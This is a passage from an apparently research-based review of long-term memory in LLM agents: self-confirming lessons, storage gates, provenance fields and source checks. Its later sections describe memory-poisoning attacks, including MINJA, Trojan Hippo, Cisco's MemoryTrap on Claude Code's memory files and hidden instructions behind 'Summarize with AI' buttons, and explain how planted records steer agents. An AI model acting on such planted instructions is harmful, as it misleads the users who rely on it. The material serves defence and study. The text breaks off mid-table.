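For every model, takeovers were less common when the verified writes came early than when they came late, though the gain from writing early fell short of the target set in advance. With 45 verified writes, takeovers occurred in 7% of runs when the writes came first and 47% when they came last. The late writes achieved nothing, since the rate without any intervention was also 47%. These rates are unreliable because they come from only three topics, and a later set of 44 topics produced takeovers in 79% of runs without intervention. But early writes also did better in a repeat with the 44 topics, which is a reason to check a conclusion soon after the agent stores it, before other records build on it.

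The second intervention was a consistency gate, which admitted an answer only if it agreed with most of the records the model had just read. The gate helped, or at least did no harm, with all five models when one in ten starting records was false, but it made results worse with all five when nine in ten were false. In a later repeat with three models, average contamination was between 73% and 93% without the gate, and all three models finished above 99% with it. The agent had written most of the records used to check its answers, so once most of them contained the error, the gate rejected corrections. This test does not cover the more elaborate gates used in existing products.

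For the third, the researchers replaced one of the eight retrieved records with a line giving the agent's previous answer. This helped or made no difference for four of five models in the mostly true store, but the result depended on the topic. It had no clear effect in the mostly false store, where one model did worse and four tied.

The researchers last tested provenance marks, which identified where each record had come from. They expected the marks to reduce takeovers in mostly false stores, but only two of the five models improved, and some copied errors more often than before. The marks helped only when they accurately indicated which records were true. An agent's own answers can be right or wrong, so marking a record "written by the agent" does not show whether it is true. Scrambled marks, which carried no information, gave results closer to those of misleading marks than to those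 of accurate ones. The researchers had also proposed that a mark's effect depends only on how accurately it indicates truth, but they withdrew this when the results for marks of intermediate accuracy did not fit. The labels that worked for Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, were all correct.

### Errors that survive repeated rewriting

Many agents keep a single running summary instead of a growing list, and rewrite it after each step. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies this design. The model writes each new summary from its current subtask, the previous summary, its last action and the latest observation, so an error in one summary becomes part of the input to the next. If the summary wrongly lists a preparatory step as done, and later observations do not mention that step, nothing in the input would lead the model to remove the claim.

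The researchers call this persistence "self-consistency bias". They followed individual claims through one run of a baseline agent and found errors that stayed in the summary after an observation had corrected them. They also distinguish errors that came back after a correction from errors that disappeared without one. A single run is enough to show that this can happen, but not to estimate how often.

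Most of the paper compares four additions to the model's training. One made the model predict rewards, another made it predict what would happen next, a third matched its summaries to reference summaries, and a fourth made it less sensitive to changes in the previous summary. The tests were ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, text simulations of science experiments and household tasks. Reward prediction alone led to the best task scores, higher than using all four additions together. This doesn't show that reward prediction removed more errors, because the claim-by-claim analysis covered only the baseline, a model trained only to imitate demonstrations. The researchers also point out that a summary can contain fewer errors because it leaves out history, so a fair test must also count the correct facts it keeps.

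### When the agent stops looking

When an agent acts on a stored conclusion, it can miss the evidence that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose calls to an online service, "API X", time out several times. The agent stores "API X failed" and avoids the service from then on. A temporary limit on the number of requests may have caused the timeouts, but the agent would have to try again to find out. Replacing the record with "API X is operational" doesn't solve the problem for long, because the next timeout reverses it.

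In this loop, a mistaken verdict will probably last longer if it leads the agent to avoid something than if it leads the agent to use it. If the purchasing agent wrongly concluded that Brandt was reliable, it would keep ordering, and late deliveries would soon correct it. If it wrongly concluded that Brandt was unreliable, it would stop ordering and see no deliveries that could correct the mistake.

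The system that the paper proposes, BeliefMem, stores several explanations with a probability for each. When a new observation supports an explanation, the system applies what statisticians call a noisy-OR update:

new probability = 1 − (1 − old probability) × (1 − strength of the new evidence)

For example, an explanation with probability 0.6 that receives evidence of strength 0.5 rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The system caps the probability at 0.99 and cuts it to 0.25 if an observation supports a rival explanation. The probabilities of rival explanations need not add up to 1. At retrieval, the agent sees the alternatives with their probabilities, so it still has a reason to retry the service.

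BeliefMem had the best average score among the memory systems in its paper's comparisons on LoCoMo and ALFWorld. In LoCoMo, the agent answers questions about a finished conversation, so the benchmark cannot test what happens when an agent's actions affect the evidence it later sees. ALFWorld does involve acting, but an average task score does not measure how often an agent recovered from an early wrong conclusion.

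The method also has gaps that matter for a case like Brandt's. It stores only explanations that some observation has supported, so it will not store the strike if nothing in the order logs mentions the port. An untested explanation becomes harder to retrieve over time, but its probability does not change. The update also treats each piece of evidence as new. If the system counted the agent's own September note as an observation, the probability that Brandt is unreliable would rise without another delivery, and the two loops would reinforce each other. Chen and colleagues ask whether a growing majority of false records would raise such probabilities in the same way, but they leave the question open.

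### Lessons drawn from luck

The acting loop often starts with bad luck. A sound choice goes wrong once, and the agent writes a lesson against repeating it. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) measured this step in 256 invented situations. In each, an agent could use either of two tools for a recurring task, such as sending invoices. The log of past runs covered at least 180 uses of each tool. The better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%, so one more success or failure could not change which was better.

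Nakayashiki scripted a previous run that used one of the tools and ended in either success or a temporary failure. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, following the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published method for turning an agent's past runs into stored advice. ReasoningBank has separate instructions for successes and failures. Next, a fresh session of the same model received the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, and named the tool it would use first. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers. Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before the main test began.

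After the better tool failed by chance, models given the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when they were given an irrelevant note instead. When the session showed that the previous run had succeeded, models with the same lesson chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The harm came from combining the lesson with news of the failure, even though the lesson added no information to the log and the result.

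Some of these choices were defensible. In half of the situations, the log explicitly described failures as independent one-off events, and the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points. The effect was about 18 points in the other half, where a careful person might also read a recent failure as a sign that the tool was currently broken. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no such effect (0.2 points).

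In an exploratory breakdown by model, six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, let the chance failure influence their next choice, with an effect of up to 35 points. For three Claude 5.5 models and two GPT-6 models, the estimated effect was below 10 points. Each model read only lessons it had written itself, so the comparison doesn't show whether the less affected models wrote more careful lessons or read them more critically.

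The test covers one lesson, read once, and the models never carried out their choice. It does not show how often real agents meet such situations. It was easier than real work in one respect, because the model could check the lesson against a log of hundreds of runs. The purchasing agent has only three orders as evidence, and its record omits that number.

Changing the instructions for writing lessons helped. ReasoningBank instructs the model to write recovery procedures after a failure, which presupposes that something needs fixing. Nakayashiki added a note telling the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and the rate of wrong choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%. The rate fell to 3.1% with a single instruction that covered both successes and failures and let the model state that nothing needed to change. Neither version met the study's target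 for reducing harm on every model. The second version changed two things, so the option to draw no lesson may account for only part of the gain.

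## The argument against storing conclusions automatically, and the case for it

Better instructions reduce the number of bad lessons a model writes, but an agent that stores everything it writes will still store the rest. The argument for a check before storage has four premises:

1. Models draw wrong conclusions at a rate that matters.
2. An agent uses a stored conclusion more often than one in a single answer, and questions it less.
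3. A false record usually costs more than a missing one.
4. Checking a record costs less before the agent has used it.

If these premises hold, an agent should by default check a conclusion before storing it in persistent memory, for example by having a second model review it, querying the ordering system again or asking a person. The third premise has the weakest support because the tests that bear on it have conflicting results.

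### How often models store wrong lessons

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies the "self-confirmation trap", in which an agent makes an error during a task and then writes a lesson that endorses it. In the paper's example, the rules forbid customers to pay for a reservation change with travel certificates. The agent tries this anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try again, which still recommends the forbidden payment.

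Three annotators looked for such lessons in memories from simulated retail customer service, without knowing which method produced each one. When an agent simply reflected on its own run, 22% of its lessons were traps. The rate was 16% for ReasoningBank and 11% for a version that compares four runs of the same task. Every task in the sample had at least one failed run, so the rates are probably lower on easier work. The paper does not give the number of lessons, which makes the precision of these figures hard to judge.

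One objection is that better models make fewer mistakes. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested ExpeL, an older method in which a model extracts general rules from its past runs. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, these rules cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 29.3% to 7.2%, but raised the rate of Gemma 4 31B, a much stronger model on these tasks, from 72.7% to 96.7%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Gemma's rate fell from 43.3% to 38.6% with the same method.

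Better models also do not prevent errors caused by missing information, such as the port strike that was not recorded in the order logs. Even a low error rate produces many false records if the agent stores enough conclusions. An agent that stores 2,000 conclusions a year and gets 2% of them wrong adds 40 false records a year.

### What agents gain from unreviewed lessons

A store can contain many errors and still be useful overall. *ReasoningBank* (2025) reports that lessons from an agent's successes and failures consistently improve its performance. Later papers that reran this method and similar ones usually found gains too.

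*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test. Its DeepSeek V4 Flash agent wrote up to three lessons from each past run and used them on new tasks in eight test sets. Nobody reviewed the lessons, and the average score rose from 79.5 to 87.0. *Just-in-Time Memory* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, tested GPT-5.4 with lessons it had written using ReasoningBank. The table compares these results with weaker ones. Its scores are mostly success rates. τ²-bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company.

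| Agent and test | Source | No memory | With unreviewed lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, eight test sets | Lee and colleagues | 79.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.4, ALFWorld | Zhou and colleagues | 62.6 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.4, τ²-bench | Zhou and colleagues | 65.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.4, WebShop | Zhou and colleagues | 32.6 | 33.6 |
| Three open-weight models, three tests | Wang and colleagues | 40.6 | 49.0 |
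| MiniMax-M2.1, new τ²-bench tasks | Zhu and colleagues | 76.4 | 76.5 |

The usefulness of stored lessons depends partly on the quality of the model that writes them. When GPT-5.4 read lessons written by Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, its success rate on WebShop fell from 32.6% to 29.5%.

An average can also rise despite new failures if there are more new successes, so Lee and colleagues counted the two separately. With unreviewed lessons, the agent failed 6.5% of the time on tasks it usually solved without memory. When run again without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on the same tasks, so the lessons did not make it less dependable in this test. Three older memory methods did no better than the rerun or did worse.

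The researchers then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to explain 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. It attributed 20% of them to a wrong lesson and another 32% to lessons that the agent misused, applied in the wrong situation or chose over a better one. It found no link to memory in the remaining 48%. A gate that rejects false lessons would therefore address only a minority of these failures.

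These results come from tasks with a clear outcome, and in several tests the model was told whether each past run had succeeded. A purchasing agent rarely gets such feedback on whether its opinion of a supplier is right.

### Repeated use and the option of filtering later

A wrong remark in a single answer affects one reader, but an agent that stores the remark can retrieve it for every similar task. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how closely agents follow what they retrieve. They stored past tasks with the agent's own outputs and showed the agent the most similar ones as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the new output resembled the stored output. They call this "experience-following", which helps when the stored output is right but also spreads stored errors to new tasks.

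They tested three agents: one that answered questions about patient records, one that planned a car's path and one that classified network attacks. Each began with 100 to 180 examples and followed one of four rules for adding more. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent added to memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
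| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs that a model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Two agents did worse when they stored everything than when they added nothing, and the third did almost the same. The researchers simulated a human reviewer by using the answer key, so the last row shows what an ideal gate could achieve. Most of the tests ran on GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also tended to follow stored examples.

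Storing everything and relying on retrieval to filter it later can lower an agent's success rate. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of this approach. Their system normally keeps logs only of past runs that a model classified as successful. When it kept every log and labelled each one as a success or failure, success rates fell by 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points on ALFWorld and 2.3 to 3.4 points on WebShop, even though the model that read the logs was given the labels.

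Zhu and colleagues found a related pattern with a different model, GLM-4.7. Its success rate was 78.1% without memory, 82.5% with one retrieved ReasoningBank lesson and 79.3% with three. When the lessons had passed a review, the success rate rose from 86.0% with one lesson to 88.6% with three. The decline with unreviewed lessons could be due to irrelevant lessons rather than false ones, so the result is only suggestive. Both papers indicate that filtering lessons before storage has some value that later filtering does not replace.

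### False records and missing records

Zhu and colleagues directly measured how false lessons affect an agent's success rate. They selected new retail tasks for which an ordinary search returned a lesson that annotators had confirmed as a trap, and ran the agent 60 times in each of three conditions. It succeeded in 40% of runs with the false lesson, 55% with the lesson removed and 65% with a corrected version. The false lesson therefore lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points compared with removing it, while lacking the correct lesson lowered it by 10. This supports the third premise, but the margin is modest and the tasks were chosen because a false lesson was present.

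Wang and colleagues found the opposite in a small test on AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks through simulated apps. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills for the same purpose, one with a correct procedure and one with a wrong one. On 30 tasks, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. It completed five fewer tasks without skills than with correct ones, and one fewer with wrong skills than with none. A difference of one task could easily be chance, but the test does not support the idea that false records usually do more harm than missing ones.

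Failing to store a lesson can also be dangerous. Suppose a fraudster emails the purchasing agent new bank details for a supplier, and the agent pays. A strict storage rule might reject the lesson "phone the supplier before accepting new bank details" because it is based on a single incident. The agent could then pay the next fraudster too. If the lesson had been unnecessary, storing it would only have led to a few extra phone calls.

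Storing the verdict on Brandt, by contrast, does more harm than leaving it out. She loses orders and the company may pay more elsewhere, whereas without the verdict the agent would only have to compare her quote again, which takes little time. So the third premise holds for some records but not others, depending on what the agent does because of them. A confidence threshold can take this difference in harm into account.

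### When a check is cheapest

An unchecked conclusion affects later actions, and the logs of those actions can become the evidence for new conclusions. Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction". Deleting the original conclusion does not change the logs it influenced, so there is more to repair when the check comes late. Checking early also helped in the feedback experiments by Chen and colleagues, where the timing of verified records mattered more than their number.

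The evidence that flawed lessons lead to more flawed lessons is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged lessons whose retrieval was associated with lower success, then looked at later lessons derived from runs that had used them. In most of the six settings, these later lessons were more likely to be flagged than other lessons, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, which would make both the original and later lessons look harmful even if they weren't. The researchers also had not checked the totals against the underlying logs.

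The main objection to early checks is that they take time and reject true conclusions. Zhu and colleagues designed a review in which two models must both approve a lesson. Of every 100 candidate lessons, 80 were correct. The review rejected about 14 of these and 18 of the 20 wrong ones. It raised the number of tokens used to build the memory by about 6%, and the agent's success rate on retail tasks rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. Running each task four times to gather evidence for the lessons used far more tokens than the review.

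Checking every record when it is stored can also waste effort on records that nobody will use. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that the agent had rarely retrieved over a set period. For the patient-records agent that used a model as its gate, this cut the store from 1,881 records to 379 and lowered accuracy by only about one point. In a store like that, checking each record when it is first retrieved would take far fewer checks, and each check would still come before the record was used. But the check would delay the task, and the original evidence would still have to be available. In Brandt's case, asking about the late deliveries would have been easier in March than in September.

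The premises therefore support checking a conclusion before it influences anything important, but they do not establish that every conclusion needs the same check or that the check must always happen before storage.

### Store everything and clean up later

Mem0's current algorithm follows the first half of this policy, since it appends new facts and gives facts from the agent equal weight. Lee and colleagues also keep every lesson, but they link each one to its original run so the agent can check it when needed.

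Cleaning up memory requires a way to recognise bad records. Xiong and colleagues delete a record once the agent has retrieved it several times and the resulting outputs were poor on average. When outputs were judged against the answer key, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% for the patient-records agent and from 63.3% to 67.7% for the network agent. When a model judged them instead, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, because the model's errors sometimes led to the deletion of useful examples.

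Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version of AutoRefine, which prunes the lowest-scoring fifth of eligible lessons every two rounds. A lesson scores well if the agent often succeeds when using it. Its average success rate was 46.7%, compared with 49.0% for a simpler system that stored its conclusions without this pruning. The two systems also differed in how they wrote and retrieved lessons, so pruning may not explain the gap.

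This kind of cleaning would probably never remove the verdict on Brandt. Each time the agent avoids her and the other supplier delivers on time, the task counts as a success and the record's score improves. The policy is reasonable for frequent, low-risk tasks where a wrong lesson soon causes a visible failure, such as writing code that is tested automatically. It is a poor choice for judgments that lead the agent to avoid a person or an option.

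### Store only what passes a gate

Zhu and colleagues defend this policy and built the most elaborate version of it in these papers. Two different models each do a task twice. A third compares the four runs with the rules and the system's responses, then proposes lessons that state when they apply. The first two models review each lesson separately, and either can exclude it. This reduced the share of traps to 5%. On τ²-bench tasks not used to build the memory, the agent scored 85.1%, compared with 76.5% for simple self-reflection.

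*RSIAgent* (2026) has the agent itself check updates to its memory before they take effect. A prompt asks it to review its whole memory and correct existing advice. It may keep lessons from a failed run but must not record the failure as a verified success. This takes fewer resources than using several models, but the agent may repeat the misreading that produced the lesson. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own system, because different models can share an error and the reviewers only reread existing evidence rather than running the task again to test the lesson.

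Two reviewers with only the order logs would not discover the port strike. They could still reject "Brandt is unreliable" as too general and approve "three orders in March arrived late".

A gate makes the most sense when the agent will reuse a lesson many times and already has the evidence to judge it, as in customer service under written rules. In the driving test, where the gate was weak, storing what a model had approved led to worse results than adding nothing to memory.

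### Keep observations and recompute conclusions

Wang and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues at Salesforce, have built systems that keep logs and draw conclusions from them only when a task requires it. Both systems discard the conclusions after the task and keep the new log, although the Salesforce system keeps the log only if a model judges the run successful.

The system by Wang and colleagues first decides how to use the logs. It can show them to the agent unchanged, extract patterns of action from successful runs, turn those runs into a plan or derive warnings from failed ones. It scores each option from up to ten past attempts at similar tasks:

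score = average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of past attempts the system looks up, n is how many of them used the option, and c sets how much the system explores. The reward is the outcome of the attempt minus a small penalty for any extra model call. The average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks, and the second term favours options that the system has rarely tried.

Across three models and three tests, this system succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for logs alone, 49.0% for stored conclusions alone and 49.3% for logs combined with stored conclusions. In a further test, keeping the conclusions for later tasks instead of discarding them lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7%. The success rate of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

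Zhou and colleagues found a similar advantage with GPT-5.4. Conclusions drawn for the current task led to a success rate of 83.3% on ALFWorld and 47.5% on WebShop, compared with 77.9% and 33.6% for stored ReasoningBank lessons. On the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, however, no memory method clearly beat having no memory.

Recomputing has drawbacks that these scores don't measure. The Salesforce system needs an extra model call for every task, and its reported token savings cover the agent that does the task but not the model that reads the logs. The company must also store far more raw material, some of it personal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system gives up the benefit of reusing reliable knowledge.

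When Wang and colleagues added conclusions to the logs in their system, in the form of skills that GPT-5.5 had approved, its success rate on WebShop fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. In a system that stored only conclusions, the same filter had raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. They give no estimate of chance variation for either comparison.

Recomputing makes the most sense for important decisions that depend on a few logs, such as whether to reject a supplier. In September the agent would reread the logs of the three March deliveries and might draw the same wrong conclusion. But it would see that there were only three, all from the same month, and if someone had mentioned the port strike since then, it could take that into account. For a preference that emerges from hundreds of conversations, rereading them all each time would be slow, and a search might miss much of the evidence.

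## Checking where a memory came from

An agent can reread the evidence for a conclusion only if the record shows where to find it. Source validation is the check on that evidence. It consists of four separate tests, and a record can pass one and fail the next:

1. Existence: is there a source, and can the system still open it?
2. Content: does the source contain this claim, or only something close to it?
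3. Authority: is the source entitled to settle this question?
4. Independence: does the source come from outside the agent's own earlier output?

The agent's stored record, "Brandt is unreliable", fails the existence test because it has no source attached. The company could fix this by attaching the three order logs from March, which are genuine and still on file.

The logs don't support the record's general verdict on the supplier. They contain three promised dates and three arrival dates, which support only the statement "three orders in March arrived late". A link to the logs makes it possible to catch this error, but a person or program still has to compare the record with them.

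A source's authority depends on the question. The ordering system can settle when a delivery arrived, but it has no information about why it was late. The shipping company and Brandt, the supplier, both have that information, although Brandt has an interest in the answer. The head of purchasing can validly forbid further orders from Brandt, but that wouldn't make her unreliable.

The March verdict is fairly independent of the agent, since the warehouse entered the arrival dates. If the agent entered the promised dates when it placed the orders, one of the two dates in each comparison came from the agent, and someone should check those dates against Brandt's confirmations. The September note, "chose another supplier because Brandt is unreliable", is not independent at all. Its source exists and contains the claim, but that source is the agent's own March verdict.

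### What a record needs to carry

The tests need data, which the system has to save along with the record's text:

| Provenance field | For the March record | Test it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the source, with the passage used | Three order logs, lines with the dates | Existence, content |
| Channel through which it arrived | Ordering system, not email or a web page | Authority |
| Person or system that made the original statement | Warehouse staff, for the arrival dates | Authority |
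| Date of the source and date of reading | March, for both | Authority, if the facts can change |
| Process that wrote the record | Automatic consolidation after a session | Independence |
| Earlier records used in writing it | None | Independence |

The software around the model should fill in the fields that record a memory's source. If the model does this, it can leave the source out, invent one, or copy a false one from the text it is reading. For example, if a web page says that the head of purchasing has approved a new supplier, the model might well record the head of purchasing as the source. The program that fetched the page can record the address it contacted, which the text on the page can't change.

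The program can log which records were in the context window when the model wrote a conclusion, but not which of them the model relied on. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues call this kind of connection a "candidate" link because content may have passed from the source into the claim, but nobody has established that the source supports it. They treat protection against later changes as a separate property of a provenance record, and found little reporting of tamper-evident logs in the 71 works they reviewed. A source field that anyone with access to the memory files can edit offers little more assurance than the model's own text.

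### Linking a lesson to the run behind it

WikiTrace, a system by Lee and colleagues, lets an agent open the source of a lesson it has stored. A model reads each of the agent's past runs and writes lessons and a diagnosis of why the run succeeded or failed. Code then attaches the run's number to every lesson. Because the model handles only one run at a time, there is no doubt about which run a lesson came from. However, the system never merges lessons, so its store is full of duplicates and contradictions.

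On a new task, the agent receives all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past runs. Its instructions are to open a lesson's source when the lesson lacks a needed detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and to open it again whenever an action fails.

Checking a rule against the run it came from can catch errors like one described in the paper. In a household task, the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. It followed a rule written by ExpeL, the older method from the previous section, which treated such tasks as complete once the object was beside the lit lamp. The agent failed, although it could solve the task without memory. The run behind the rule contradicted it, because a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several turns and the task ended only when the agent picked it up.

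The 355 failures from the previous section came from five memory methods, including WikiTrace, and 52% of them traced to a memory item the agent had followed. Rereading the source can reveal that an item is wrong (70 cases) or outside its proper scope (41 cases), so it could help directly with 111 of the 355 failures (31%).

Adding source links to the lessons raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2. On tasks the agent usually solved without memory, failures fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. Wrong or out-of-scope lessons caused 13 of the failures examined, down from 26. Each task cost about 17% more. With a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, the score rose less, from 90.9 to 92.7.

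The links may not account for all of the improvement, because agents with links were also told to check, and the comparison group was not. In the three simulated text worlds, agents that had links but never opened one still beat the comparison group by 0.6 to 12.4 points, and they reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. A prompt that encourages caution could explain some of that. Opening a source was most useful after something had gone wrong, when the lead averaged 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 when nothing had gone wrong.

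The experiment also avoided the problem of independence, because the researchers collected every source run from an agent without memory. A working purchasing agent's memory would influence its logs. The March verdict led to a decision recorded in the September log, so a link to that log would lead the agent back to its own opinion. Lee and colleagues caution that a link lets the agent check a lesson but "does not verify the insight".

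### Admitting records by the quality of their source

A gate can also use the source before storage. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, score each candidate record K on three signals:

S(K) = w₁ × reputation + w₂ × novelty + w₃ × reliability

Reputation covers the contributor's history and standing. Reliability is the source's tier, based on features such as peer review or institutional backing. Novelty is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the candidate record and any record already in the store. The weights w₁ to w₃ set how much each signal counts, and in the experiments reputation counted most. The gate admits a candidate record if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise moves it to an archive, from which the system can restore it.

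The first test used 10 correct facts and 40 false ones that closely resembled the questions. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13.3% of questions correctly when the store held all 50 records. With the gate, which let through about 13 of them, it answered every question correctly. The researchers then tried other material and compared the gate with a filter at reading time, in which the model scores each retrieved passage before it answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when false records outnumbered correct ones by eight to one.

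| Facts in the store | No filter | Filter at reading | Gate at writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts from Wikipedia | 72.6 | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| Claims from recent research papers | 45.2 | 83.2 | 93.6 |
| Invented measurements of drugs | 32.0 | 80.2 | 96.6 |

A filter at reading can choose only among the passages that the search returned, and in a store this polluted the search may not return a correct one. With eight retrieved passages, the filter also needs nine model calls for each question, eight to score the passages and one to answer. The gate uses data about the source instead of calling a model, so each question needs only the call that answers it.

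These results depend on source labels that were nearly always right. The first test deliberately paired correct facts with high-reputation sources and false ones with low-reputation sources. On the Wikipedia facts, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points when the researchers removed the reliability signal, and they conclude that the method doesn't need a signal tied to the truth. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model wrote many of the false statements. Those statements had no real publisher, so the researchers must have assigned their reputation as well.

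They also tested what happens when trusted sources contain errors. Accuracy was 98% when every verified source was correct, 78% when 5% of them were wrong, 52% when 20% were wrong and 30% when 30% were wrong. These figures are rough because each of the five runs covered only ten subjects, but one would expect accuracy to fall, since the gate checks the source instead of the claim.

Reputation is also a poor substitute for authority, because a source gets the same score whatever the question. The company's ordering system would score high and an email from Brandt about the port strike would probably score low, but only the email addresses the cause of the delays. The tests also didn't include conclusions written by an agent. If a conclusion inherits its source's score, an agent that concludes from the order logs that "Brandt is unreliable" will store that conclusion with the logs' high score.

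### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning is an attack that plants a false or harmful record for the agent to use later. It works through the same steps that store honest mistakes. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, describes the writing step as

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here Mₜ is the memory after session t, τₜ is the log of that session, and U is the product's procedure for extracting and merging records. The log includes the results of tool calls, so anyone who controls a web page or email that the agent reads controls part of τₜ, even without access to the memory software, the agent's instructions or the user's requests.

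Some attacks are designed to go unnoticed for a long time. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) studies a record that enters memory through a single untrusted input, such as an email, and has no effect until the user raises a sensitive subject. *DriftGuard* (2026) lists other variants, including records disguised as technical facts and sets of fragments that are harmless individually but harmful together. A gate that examines one candidate record at a time is unlikely to detect such fragments.

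A University of Calgary study examined the delay between an attack on an agent's memory and its visible effects, using 2,614 simulated attack sequences of four types. One of its researchers describes the study in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. Evaluations that examined each step separately could miss attacks that changed the agent's behaviour gradually or waited for a trigger. These attacks became visible only in later interactions. Passing a check at the time of storage is therefore weak evidence that a record is harmless. Because the sequences were simulated, the study does not measure how common such attacks are.

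The best-known success rates come from MINJA, short for "memory injection attack", presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The attacker only sends ordinary queries, which makes the attack especially dangerous where several users share one memory. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, MINJA planted its records in more than 95% of attempts and achieved the attacker's goal in more than 70%, on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. According to a January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records, these figures came from idealised conditions, and nobody had studied realistic deployments well enough. The three models are also old now.

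The amount of honest material around a false claim makes a large difference to whether an agent stores it. In the tests of OpenClaw in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the worst-case rates reported earlier came from an agent that read a single false post and was then explicitly asked to save anything useful from the session. When the false post was one of 20, the agent stored it after the same request in 29% of runs instead of 91%. The post influenced a later session in 18% of runs instead of 76%, and in 11% if the agent could also search the web.

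The user's wording also affected what the agent stored. It stored none of the false posts when the user didn't ask it to save anything, but 27% of single posts when the user casually suggested jotting down anything interesting. All these runs used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the signs of credibility around a post. Comments that all agreed with the false claim misled the agent more than a moderator's name on the post did. An attacker can easily fake such agreement by opening several accounts. Ten comments from one person count as one source, so the independence test should check whether the sources are independent of each other as well as of the agent.

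### An attack on the memory files

Researchers at Cisco planted notes in Claude Code's memory with an attack they named MemoryTrap. A user asked the agent to set up an untrusted software project and approved the installation of its packages. Code in the project then overwrote the agent's memory files for every project on the machine. The version they tested loaded the start of these files into its system prompt, whose instructions carry the most weight with the model. With the planted notes in place, the agent recommended insecure ways to store passwords and gave no warning.

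This was a demonstration, and the researchers reported it to Anthropic before publishing. Version 2.1.50 of Claude Code removed user memories from the system prompt. According to Cisco, Anthropic also said that it treats a machine's user and any program running under that user's account as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. The fix reduces the influence of a planted note, but it doesn't establish who wrote the note.

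A provenance field inferred from the file's location would have been wrong here, because the planted text was in the folder for the agent's own notes. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a write-up for the security organisation OWASP, asks how many other agent tools trust their stored context in the same way.

Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, describes a related problem called "trust laundering" in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*. A system mixes untrusted data with trusted data, and the result passes as ordinary reasoning. For example, a supplier profile might combine the company's order logs with a competitor's web page. The safe rule would be to trust such a profile no more than its least trustworthy source, but most summaries draw on something doubtful and would soon all have the lowest standing. Keeping statements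 from different sources in separate records avoids this problem but makes the memory longer.

### Attempts outside research

Companies already try to write to the memory of other people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found businesses hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. When a visitor clicks the button, their assistant receives the hidden instructions along with the request for a summary. The instructions are meant to make the assistant favour the company in later conversations. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

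These figures count attempts, whether or not an assistant stored the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it, but they do show who has a motive to try. A packaging importer that competes with Brandt could use such a button to make an assistant remember it as the trusted supplier, and the manager who clicked the button would see only a summary.

### Scoring records for risk

The security company Forcepoint has proposed a check meant to catch planted memories. The system, which Faizan describes in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, stores every memory with its source, the type of source, the process that created it and whether a user has confirmed it. It then adds up points for warning signs. If the total is high, it rejects the memory, quarantines it, marks it as untrusted or asks the user.

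The table applies his points to three records. The first follows his example, in which hidden text on a web page presents an unknown firm as the official emergency travel provider. The third covers a case in which Brandt has really changed banks and asks the company to use the new account from now on.

| Warning sign | Points | Fake travel provider | "Brandt is unreliable" | Brandt's new bank account |
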